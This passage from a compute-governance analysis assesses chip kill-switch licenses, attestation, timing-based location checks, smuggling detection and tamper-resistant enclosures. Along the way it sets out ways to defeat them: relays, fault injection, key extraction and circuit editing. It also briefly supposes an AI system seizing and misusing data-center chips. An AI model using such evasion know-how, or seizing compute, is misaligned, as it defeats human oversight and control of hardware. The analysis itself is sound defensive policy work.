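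Thieves and smugglers have to unplug the chips to move them, so the embedded design would stop them immediately, however long the licenses last. It would also let retreating staff disable the chips much faster than they could lay charges in a refinery. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how countries could enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. An invading army might lock the chips by accident if it knocked out the local grid and the backup generators failed. License length matters most when a host government takes over a working site, because it can keep the electricity on.

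### When nobody knows about the seizure

These figures assume that the authorizer stops issuing licenses at the moment of the seizure. It would do so after an invasion or an open expropriation, but someone has to discover a hidden seizure first. If that takes 180 days, the seizer can use the chips for those 180 days plus whatever time remains on the last license, so it hardly matters whether licenses last a day or a month.

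Petrie notes that the user of smuggled chips would have to submit false license applications. The smuggler described in the first section set up a shell company and a data center in Malaysia to fool inspectors, and a similar front could also apply for licenses. But each application gives the regulator another chance to ask questions or send an inspector, whereas under ordinary export controls the paperwork may end with the sale. Requiring proof of the chips' location with each renewal would make the deception harder.

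Expiring licenses do even less against an insider who runs unauthorized work, or an AI system that has taken over the machines. The chips are still in their racks, and the owner's software keeps renewing their licenses. Once the owner notices, it can cut the power or revoke the intruder's access without a license scheme. Expiring licenses would help only if the intruder had also kept the owner from reaching the site's controls.

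### Short licenses and honest owners

Licenses stop arriving both when a data center is seized and when its network cable breaks, and the chip can't detect which has happened. Any license that lasts long enough to keep legitimate chips running through an outage will therefore keep captured chips running for the same time.

Suppose each new license tops a chip up to 73 hours, and the owner's software renews it every hour. The chip then always has between 72 and 73 hours left. The owner's chips can keep running through a three-day outage, but someone who seizes 100,000 of them gets more than 7.2 million chip-hours. Renewing every minute would make almost no difference, because nearly all of those hours come from the three-day reserve. Shrinking the reserve means either accepting more risk that an outage stops the owner's chips or making long outages less likely. Petrie suggests licenses that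 last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

Without a reserve, an outage also leaves chips idle, and that loss can be estimated. Suppose again that chips get a new license only when the old one runs out, and that a site with 100,000 chips loses its connection for three days. With daily licenses, each chip is idle for two and a half days on average, and the owner loses 6 million chip-hours. With 30-day licenses, only a tenth of the licenses run out during the outage, and the owner loses 360,000 chip-hours. The owner therefore loses about 5.6 million more chip-hours with daily licenses in each such outage, but denies a seizer 34.8 million more in each seizure. If the owner cared equally about both, daily licenses would be worthwhile only if seizures were at least a sixth as common as three-day outages. For most data centers they surely aren't, since there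 is no reported case of an army capturing a large one in working order. An owner might accept daily licenses at a lower rate of seizures if it cared far more about an enemy's computing than about its own idle time, but seizures would still have to be a real possibility.

The authorizer could shorten the licenses when danger grows, but it can't recall those it has already issued. A site on 30-day licenses would have to start switching a month before an attack to have all its chips on daily ones in time. The owner may also need its chips most during a war, when an enemy could stop a data center on daily licenses within a day by cutting distant cables.

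Chips in the embedded design also need new licenses every time they lose power. If a storm took out both the electricity and the network, and the electricity came back before the network did, the site couldn't restart, however long its old licenses were meant to last. Someone would have to collect the chips' nonces, get them to the authorizer and bring back new licenses.

Some data centers have no outside connection, to protect military or commercial secrets. The firmware design suits them fairly well, since the owner can send the regulator a list of chip IDs, by email if necessary, and load the licenses by hand. The embedded design requires fresh data from the chips at each renewal. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that it may raise fears of leaks. If every chip sent that much, 100,000 chips renewing daily would send a gigabyte of random-looking numbers a day, which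 the site's security staff could not easily tell from encrypted secrets.

### What exists today

Much of the technology needed for the firmware design already exists. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, though the commercial versions generally aren't meant to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The license itself has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to activate features already present in their server processors. Intel now appears to have dropped the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the project's public code in November 2025. The program's end may indicate what customers will tolerate, but it isn't evidence that the technique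 fails, because Intel On Demand was a way of selling features.

Nobody has yet combined the necessary components on an AI accelerator. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware. Ansari (2026) rates built-in off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Even so, six of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included firmware-based licensing, kill switches or both.

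Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could build a proof of concept for the firmware version in three months and a more robust version in six, and that existing chips could have it within a year. The changes would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't have to work out what kind of program was running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the project would need substantial help from the chip's designers, because secure boot accepts only signed firmware.

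American legislation may give chipmakers a reason to build related features, but not remote disabling itself. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November 2026, deals with tracking where chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow tracking through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. A chip that reports its location will still run for whoever has it, unless its designers have also built in a way to disable it.

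New hardware would take much longer than firmware. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately protected chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the whole changeover to a broader system of built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. That includes one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started work at the beginning of 2027, the changeover would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. This assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. Slower growth would lengthen the changeover.

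A faster option is to replace a part beside the processor, such as the controller a chip uses to exchange data with other chips. Petrie and Aarne think third parties might be able to do this for existing accelerators, but warn that an attacker could separate such a part more easily than one built into the chip.

### The chips already installed

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The embedded off-switch can't be added to any of these chips because it is part of the silicon. Some could run the firmware version, but only if they already have the right security features and their owners install it. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments could require the update or chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. The owner would also have to raise the chip's minimum firmware version so that it won't load the old, unlocked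 firmware, and the chip could send signed evidence of this.

Whether a chip's owner will agree to a lock depends on whom it is meant to stop. A smuggler's customer will never install one willingly. A company that fears losing its data center to a hostile government or an invading army has good reason to install one if it trusts the authorizer. It must install the lock before the seizure, because a captor with unlocked chips can decline the update.

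The stock of unlocked chips will shrink faster as a share of total computing power than in absolute terms. A study that Petrie cites found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. The old chips that hadn't worn out would matter less to someone hoping to train a leading model, but would still be useful for running existing ones.

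A treaty would need locks on nearly all of the world's chips, but an owner worried about seizure needs them only at its own sites. A company could install its first locked chips where it thinks a seizure is most likely. The chips in today's data centers don't have these locks, so anyone who captured a working data center and had the electricity to run it could keep using its chips for as long as they lasted.

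## Attestation and location verification: what they add and what they cannot stop

Licenses do little against a hidden seizure until the authorizer learns that it should stop renewing them. Attestation and location verification could help it find out sooner. Attestation lets the authorizer check which chip a license request comes from and what firmware that chip runs, while location verification lets it check roughly where the chip is.

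### What an attestation report proves

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a GPU from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust and wants evidence that the GPU is genuine before sending it any data.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as its own.
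2. When the GPU starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It combines this with the fused secret to produce another key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for that key with the device identity key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key back to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one supplied, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
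4. The GPU sends its report, signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier downloads a signed list of the correct hashes from Nvidia and compares them. If any hash doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

In confidential computing, the verifier is usually software in the customer's protected virtual machine, but an authorizer could run a verifier in another country. The authorizer would need to send a fresh nonce with each request so that the chip's holder couldn't resend an old report.

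If every check succeeds, the authorizer has good evidence that a particular Nvidia GPU produced the report and that it started with firmware Nvidia recognizes. In a license scheme, this would let the authorizer confirm that a chip has the licensing firmware before relying on it. But a captured GPU with its original firmware still passes every check, because the report doesn't include the GPU's location, its owner or the programs its user is running.

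Nvidia could revoke a stolen GPU's certificate, and anyone who asked the GPU for an attestation report would then reject it. This would hurt a thief who wanted to rent the GPU to customers who insist on attestation, but a thief could still use it privately. Someone who seized the chips would also have plenty of time to try sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model leaves out such attacks.

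### Measuring distance with light

A chip could report its GPS position, but satellite signals are weak inside data centers, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes the main alternative. In their design, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back.

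Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the chip is d kilometers from the landmark, the signal has to cover 2d kilometers, which takes at least

2d ÷ 200,000 seconds = d × 10 microseconds

A reply that arrives after one millisecond came from at most 100 km away. The holder can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the measurement gives an upper limit on the distance. Methods that estimate an exact position from the delays are easier to fool. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delays could shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected.

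IAPS illustrated the method with real network delays to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip there could be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the limit at 4,848 km. A regulator would learn from this second result only that the chip's owner had failed to show it was outside Shanghai, and couldn't conclude that it was there.

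Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, and light in a straight fiber would take 6.8 milliseconds to cover that distance. Ordinary internet traffic takes longer because it follows winding routes and waits in routers. A smuggler who leased a private fiber line could get much closer to 6.8 milliseconds, though not down to Tokyo's 4.665 milliseconds. IAPS estimated that a private line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, a small expense for someone with thousands of smuggled chips.

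Radio and laser links through the air are faster still, since light in air travels at nearly 300,000 km per second. A straight link could carry a signal from Shanghai to Osaka in about 4.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the 4.665 milliseconds the ordinary connection from Tokyo takes. To guard against this, the verifier could assume the higher speed for every signal. But the Tokyo signal's time would then allow a distance of 1,400 km, and an honest owner in Tokyo could no longer show that the chip wasn't in Shanghai. In trials with real network delays, IAPS found that this stricter rule might fail chips whose owners had reported their location honestly more than half the time.

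The equipment is cheap. IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the firmware alone at up to $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $2.5 million a year would pay for nearly 400 servers at the highest running cost IAPS gave, so the two estimates are probably for very different networks.

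An owner who fears seizure needs to know whether the chips are still in their own building, not just whether they are outside China. To verify this, the owner would want a landmark very close by, but whoever captured the building might capture the landmark too. IAPS warns that an attacker who controls landmarks can make them report false times, and cites research in which controlling a third of them shifted the apparent location by about 700 km.

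### Making sure the right chip answers

Timing cannot verify a chip's location if a thief can take the chip away and leave a decoy near the landmark to answer for it. The chip's signature prevents this as long as its key stays secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify a GPU even if an attacker had extracted the key, using small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model.

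In Tee and Happel's test, many processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from one GPU to the next. Before selling each GPU, the manufacturer would record its results for a large set of random starting values. Later, a verifier would pick an unused value from that set, send it to the GPU and compare the result with the record. On 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, Tee and Happel matched the result to the right GPU 98.8% of the time with one run, and every time when they used the better of two runs.

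Each run took about 2.9 seconds, however, which is a very long time for measuring distance. A holder who overclocked the GPU to make the calculation 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of fiber. The verifier could use the fingerprint for identity and a quick signed reply for distance, but that reply would depend on the secret key that the fingerprint was supposed to replace. Tee and Happel acknowledge the danger of a faster calculation, and they have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable after transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

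### How far a relay can hide

A smuggler can also let the real chip answer, but pass its signals through a relay in a permitted place. The relay adds delay, and the verifier can notice this only if honest replies take a predictable amount of time. If T is the longest round trip the verifier accepts and T<sub>min</sub> is the fastest honest one, a relay could be as long as

(T − T<sub>min</sub>) ÷ 10 microseconds per kilometer

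*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes to shrink this slack by keeping the internet and the server's own software out of the chip's connection. The GPU's package would also contain a 5G radio, cryptographic circuits and a switch that can halt computation. The radio would connect to a private 5G cell at each approved site. A licensed phone carrier would run the cell so that the chips' owner couldn't interfere with it. The cell would use a low-delay type of 5G meant for tasks such as remote surgery.

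In their simulations, the slack was 2.60 milliseconds, which would hide a relay of about 260 km. For ordinary 5G it was 39.28 milliseconds, or 3,928 km by the same formula. That second distance is misleading because it rests on the two fastest of 20,000 simulated replies and assumes that a relayed reply could start out just as fast. The researchers' simulations of the relays themselves are a better guide, and in those the check over ordinary 5G rejected every reply from 2,000 km onward.

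| Length of relay | Delay from the fiber | Replies rejected, ordinary 5G | Replies rejected, 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 2.5 ms | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 5 ms | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 20 ms | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G does badly because, in the simulated setup, a device can transmit only once every 10 milliseconds. If a relay holds up a reply by a few milliseconds, the reply often still goes out in the same slot, so the delay doesn't show. 5G CATS has a slot every 1.25 milliseconds.

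A relay across a border can span less than 260 km. Kaliningrad, for example, is about 100 km from Gdansk. A single 5G CATS check would usually miss a relay between them, since it rejected only 1% of replies at 50 km and 27% at 150 km. Repeated checks do much better. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. On their simulated replies, this rule caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, typically after 374 checks, and 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay.

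### Leases that depend on location

5G CATS builds on an earlier design called PowerCATS, which sends its timing signals over power lines. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that a verifier using 5G CATS could be up to 1,410 km from a chip and still distinguish it from an idealized attacker 3,000 km away. For PowerCATS, the figure is at most 619 km. The comparison is rough because the PowerCATS result comes from a formula that assumes signals never queue, while the 5G CATS result comes from a simulation that includes scheduling delays.

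The two designs also respond differently to a failed check. PowerCATS permanently erases a key the chip needs to start. This can disable honest chips, because a verifier that accepts the fastest 99.9% of honest replies still rejects one in a thousand. Applied to the simulated 5G CATS replies, the PowerCATS rule would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. 5G CATS instead gives the chip a short "execution lease" each time it passes a check. The chip halts when the lease runs out and restarts after its next pass.

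A lease is in effect a license that the chip can renew only by showing where it is. Rajaraman and colleagues leave its length open, but it probably has to cover more than one check. At a site with 100,000 chips, about 100 chips that are where they should be would fail each check. If a lease lasted only until the next check, those 100 would pause and could hold up the others in a training run, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. If a lease covered three checks, a chip would stop only after three failures in a row, which would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening if failures were independent.

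If the chips were checked every minute and each lease lasted three checks, a seizer would get about three minutes of computing, compared with days under the licenses Petrie suggests. In exchange, the owner would depend on a local radio link. The chips halt when challenges stop arriving, so a broken base station or an enemy with a jammer could stop the whole site.

Nobody has yet shown that any of this works in a real data center. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a cell serving one chip, 300 meters from the base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real cell might serve thousands of chips inside metal racks. Their simulator lacked two of the features that make low-delay 5G fast, so real equipment could have shorter delays, but they also assumed ideal radio conditions.

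The leases were tested only by applying the rules to already simulated reply times, the same ones used to set the limit T. The simulations did not include the defense against fake base stations, in which the verifier compares the cell a chip reports with the carrier's records. The design also assumes that the holder can't tamper with the chip's package.

### Finding smuggled chips

Location checks could be most useful against smuggling, because so much of it is hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and nearly as much as the world's largest data center held in May 2026.

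Public allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That assumption is little more than an educated guess, which is one reason the interval is so wide. But even the low end would be enough for several large clusters.

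Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of finding such chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise. The study required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and reviewed five kinds:

- inspectors visiting the site
- owners mailing in chips for inspection
- inspection by video
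- software that keeps an inventory
- geolocation, which includes GPS, tracing a chip's network connections, and timing its replies

Only site visits and timed replies met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The CSET team then modeled the cost and the number of diverted chips detected in more than 10 million scenarios. Site visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This result holds across many different inputs, but it still depends on the model that all the scenarios share. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies still have serious limitations and recommended site visits as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

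A chip can answer a location check only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check therefore can't detect a diversion while chips are being shipped or stored. A smuggler can avoid the check indefinitely by never connecting the chips to a landmark. The regulator then has a list of chips that have not responded. Some are smuggled and others are broken, in transit or stored as spares, so someone has to go and find out which are which.

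Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already shipped to China. Attestation would help because a replica can't produce the right signature. An inspector could ask the staff to switch on a few servers, then check the servers' attestation reports.

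Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic than the CSET team about having owners send in randomly chosen chips. They suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office, and rate this method's effectiveness as high. They acknowledge that a smuggler could move the identifier from one chip to another, and a weakness like this may be why the CSET team rejected the method.

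### Detection and denial

Detecting a seizure does not deny the seizer the value of the chips. A chip that the owner has located but can't stop keeps its full value for its new holder, so R equals V in the first section's terms and the seizure is just as profitable.

Detection can still lead to arrests, and the fear of arrest may deter some smugglers. IAPS distinguishes attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who don't mind it. An invading army or a government that has announced an expropriation belongs to the second group, so better detection would not deter it.

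Suppose a smuggler diverts 10,000 chips that would otherwise run for three and a half years. If the chips need licenses, each license lasts a week and the smuggler has no spares.

- **Location checks without licenses.** The owner may learn of the diversion within days, but unless someone recovers the chips, the smuggler gets the full 307 million chip-hours.
- **Licenses without location checks.** If the authorizer discovers the diversion after 180 days, the smuggler gets about 44 million chip-hours.
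- **Licenses that require proof of location.** The chips stop when their current licenses run out, after three and a half days on average. The smuggler gets 840,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.3% of the full amount.

Requiring proof of location to keep a chip running also makes the silent chips much less of a problem. A chip in a crate isn't computing anything, and when the smuggler plugs it in, it needs a license. Nobody has to search for it first, because the owner has to prove where it is to get that license. This assumes that the smuggler can't relay or forge the replies, or remove the lock. Such a requirement also goes further than what American lawmakers are asking for. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

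Location checks would still be useful even if chips could securely enforce rules themselves. To enforce a rule about who may use the chips, the authorizer needs some evidence of who has them, and a change of location is one of the few signs of theft that it can check from a distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that regulators could govern self-enforcing chips remotely without knowing where they were. That is reasonable for a rule about what chips may compute, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

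Many seizures don't involve moving the chips. If an insider or an AI system misuses chips in their racks, the chips will still pass a location check. They will also pass attestation, unless whoever is misusing them has altered the firmware.

The same is true when an army or a host government takes over a working data center. The owner doesn't need a location check to learn where the chips are or that it has lost them. Under 5G CATS, the chips would keep passing the location check because they would still be the same distance from the same base station. If the verifier issued leases automatically, the chips would keep running for the captor until somebody removed the site from the approved list.

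## What tampering can undo, and at what cost

Once the authorizer has removed a captured site from the approved list and the last licenses have expired, the captor's chips won't compute. The captor can use as much time and equipment as it likes to try to remove the lock, but according to the third premise, it still can't do so cheaply across many chips.

"Tamper-proof" is a loose word for three different properties. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone holding a device to alter it or read its secrets. Tamper evidence is a trace showing that somebody tried. Tamper response is what the device does when its sensors detect an intrusion, such as erasing its keys or destroying its own circuits. A bank safe might have all three: a steel door, a seal across the hinge, and a dye pack that ruins the banknotes if a burglar cuts through.

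### Why possession matters

Someone attacking a chip over a network gets a limited number of attempts before the owner notices, fixes the flaw or disconnects the chip. A captor can fail thousands of times in private, and can destroy some chips to learn how the rest work. It can also wait for anyone, at any time in the chip's remaining life, to discover a flaw, which may let the captor bypass the chip's protections. The owner can't fix such a flaw because the captor will refuse firmware updates.

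The security features of today's processors are mostly designed for attackers who don't tamper with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's confidential computing treats the cloud provider's software as hostile but assumes the provider won't attack the silicon. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same exclusion at Intel. Both companies encrypt memory, which guards against passive copying, but their security advisories exclude active tampering with the hardware. Makers of AI accelerators exclude it too, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable states. Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or its fast links to other chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), although the later B100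 encrypts both.

These gaps are less serious for a license lock than for confidential computing, which has to keep a customer's data secret from whoever runs the machine. A lock has to stop the holder from running anything, which it can do without keeping a secret on the chip. But the firmware version of the lock relies on some of the same features, such as secure boot. Ansari cites RAND's finding that these features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

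Hardware that is vulnerable to physical tampering is usually protected by keeping it in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes certificates that show which organization manages a machine, on the reasoning that an outsider can't fit a probe to a machine in a well-guarded site. The design doesn't cover attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, as anyone who has captured a data center can.

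### Attacks that spread and attacks that don't

The main kinds of tampering differ widely in how cheaply an attacker can repeat them on the next chip.

Firmware flaws are the easiest to exploit at scale. A mistake in the program that checks licenses may let a captor skip the check with software alone, and the same method works on every chip with that firmware. Finding such a mistake can take years of expert work and may fail altogether. But even products that security specialists have designed with care can have exploitable flaws. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the root secret behind attestation on the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. Petrie and Aarne add that a company could buy information about a flaw, and might later be able to deny having used it deliberately.

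A flaw planted during design or manufacture spreads just as well, but the attacker needs access to the designer or the factory long before the seizure. Such a flaw may defeat every other protection. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a monitor for detecting attacks on AI hardware, acknowledges that a malicious circuit added at this stage could bypass any monitor on the chip. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change can affect a whole production run.

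Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If an attacker had altered 10,000 of a million chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The inspectors would still have to recognize the change among billions of transistors. If the attacker had altered the blueprint itself, every chip would match it, and only an audit of the design could reveal the flaw.

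Attackers can also induce faults in a working circuit. Briefly disturbing the power supply or firing a laser pulse at the circuit may make it miscalculate and accept a bad signature. This requires physical access, skill and fairly modest equipment. Attackers have to repeat the process on each chip and, because the effect is temporary, usually after each restart, though automation could make this easy. Designers can respond by making the chip perform the check several times, varying the timing, and adding detectors for the disturbance.

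An attacker who probes the connections between a processor and its memory can read or change data. Rezabek and colleagues recount that researchers did this in 2025 to extract attestation keys from server processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000. With a stolen key, an attacker can forge attestation reports. A smuggler might use forged reports to pose as an honest owner and apply for licenses, so an authorizer shouldn't rely on attestation alone. But the smuggler couldn't forge the licenses, because the key used to sign them was never on the chip.

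The $1,000 figure also doesn't carry over directly to AI accelerators, because the server processors had memory in removable modules, whereas accelerators like the H100 have theirs inside the same sealed package as the processor. But the research shows that an attack can be much cheaper than manufacturers assumed when they left it out of their guarantees. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

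Circuit editing is the most laborious form of tampering. A focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale, can rewire a chip so that it no longer needs permission. Petrie points out that leading AI chips have features too small for the most common of these tools to resolve. States have better laboratories, but Ansari judges that editing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for them. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. They think a state could develop a systematic process for disabling the controls on many chips, depending on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification.

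### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's embedded design aims to make physical attacks as laborious as possible. Its main security blocks contain only public keys, which the manufacturer hardwires into the circuit, so a captor has no secret to extract from them. Some backup blocks do store secrets, but Petrie would give each block a different one, so that extracting one secret doesn't open the other blocks.

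Petrie places each block's security circuits right beside the circuits that do its share of the chip's work, so that a slip while disabling the lock would damage the chip. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to edit 5,000 of them. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time and any failure ruins the chip, the share of chips that survive is

0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.7%

At 99.99% per edit, the share rises to 61%. The protection would therefore weaken considerably as the attacker's tools became more accurate.

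Time may be a bigger obstacle. At an optimistic one minute per edit, each chip would occupy a machine for three and a half days. A laboratory with 100 machines would need about a year for 10,000 chips and nine and a half years for 100,000, by which time the chips would be obsolete. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips with a built-in AI model, estimates that renting a facility for physical reverse engineering costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day. At those rates, which are only a rough guide to the cost of editing, three and a half days would cost about $17,000 to $35,000 per chip.

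Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for protection against induced faults and side channels, which are clues such as power use that can reveal a secret key. Side channels pose little threat to blocks that hold only public keys. These blocks still need protection against faults, but the chip has room for it. If the extra circuits made every block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up about 2% of an H100 instead of 0.5%.

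A mistake that all the blocks share is more dangerous. If the circuit is flawed, an attacker can use the same trick on all ten thousand copies, and redundancy doesn't help if a program can use a route through the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout for such routes, and the mix of block types would limit the harm from a flaw in any one type. The main blocks are also small enough for an auditor to examine far more thoroughly than the firmware of a modern GPU.

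### A sealed enclosure that disables the chip

A different approach puts the accelerator in a box that reacts when someone opens it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme called flexHEG, which would enclose each accelerator with its memory and a small secure processor that checks everything going in and out. The scheme could enforce many kinds of rule, including a requirement for a current license.

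A mesh of fine wires would surround the device's contents. Cutting or drilling through it would change its electrical properties, and other sensors would detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages or temperatures. A battery would keep the sensors running while the chip was unplugged, and losing battery power would also count as tampering. If it detected tampering, the device would erase its keys and apply a high voltage to thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the accelerator. Antifuses are tiny components that start disconnected, and the voltage would permanently connect them. The designers would arrange the accelerator's circuits, such as those that multiply, so that these new connections stopped them from working.

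This would make experiments expensive for a captor, since each failed attempt could destroy a chip. But destroyed chips couldn't be revived under a later deal, whereas chips disabled by an expired license could be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a later version of the proposal, makes self-destruction optional and keeps the trigger separate from the secure processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. This would stop an enemy hacker from using it to destroy a working fleet, but it would also stop the owner from using it on a captured one, whose chips would self-destruct only if the captor tried to break in.

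Similar enclosures already protect small security devices that store cryptographic keys. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must pass through the barrier. Large clusters also need frequent repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. With one accelerator per enclosure, staff could replace a faulty unit as they do now. A single enclosure around a rack of 72 would be quicker to design but would let a captor spread the cost of each break-in over 72 chips. If breaking in cost $100,000, that would be about $1,400 per chip.

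False alarms would be tolerable if they were rare and independent. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100. A cooling failure or an earthquake that set off thousands at once would be much worse, so designers can't make the sensors as sensitive as they might like.

It is hard to know how well these enclosures would withstand an attack by a state. The highest level of FIPS 140, the American certification for such devices, covers tamper response, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the current version was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the field in 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the top rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The 2024 proposal called it unclear whether states could defeat the best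 enclosures. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought they probably could, at an unknown cost per device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that physical defenses are much harder to verify mathematically than other parts of the system.

### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari proposes a more modest standard. For companies and well-funded criminals, tampering only has to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, which may be able to defeat any protection, the aim is to make tampering leave traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a government from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it.

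Tamper evidence suits a treaty because a state that wants to cheat also wants to keep its reputation for complying. It could also suit a rented data center. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections might reveal that a host government was secretly preparing to disable the locks before expropriating the site, in time for the owner to shorten the licenses or stop sending new chips. Tamper evidence is also much easier to provide than self-destruction, since it needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip.

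Tamper evidence does almost nothing once an army holds the building, because the army won't let inspectors in and everyone already knows that it has taken the chips. Petrie and colleagues consider tamper evidence useful only where someone can inspect the chips and misuse doesn't have to stop immediately. An owner who got the site back could still use broken seals to identify which chips to distrust. But the lock must resist or respond to tampering if it is to deny a captor the use of the chips in the meantime.

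### What unlocking would cost

Let F be the one-time cost of finding a way to unlock a type of chip, c the cost of applying it to each one, and n the number of chips. The total is

F + c × n

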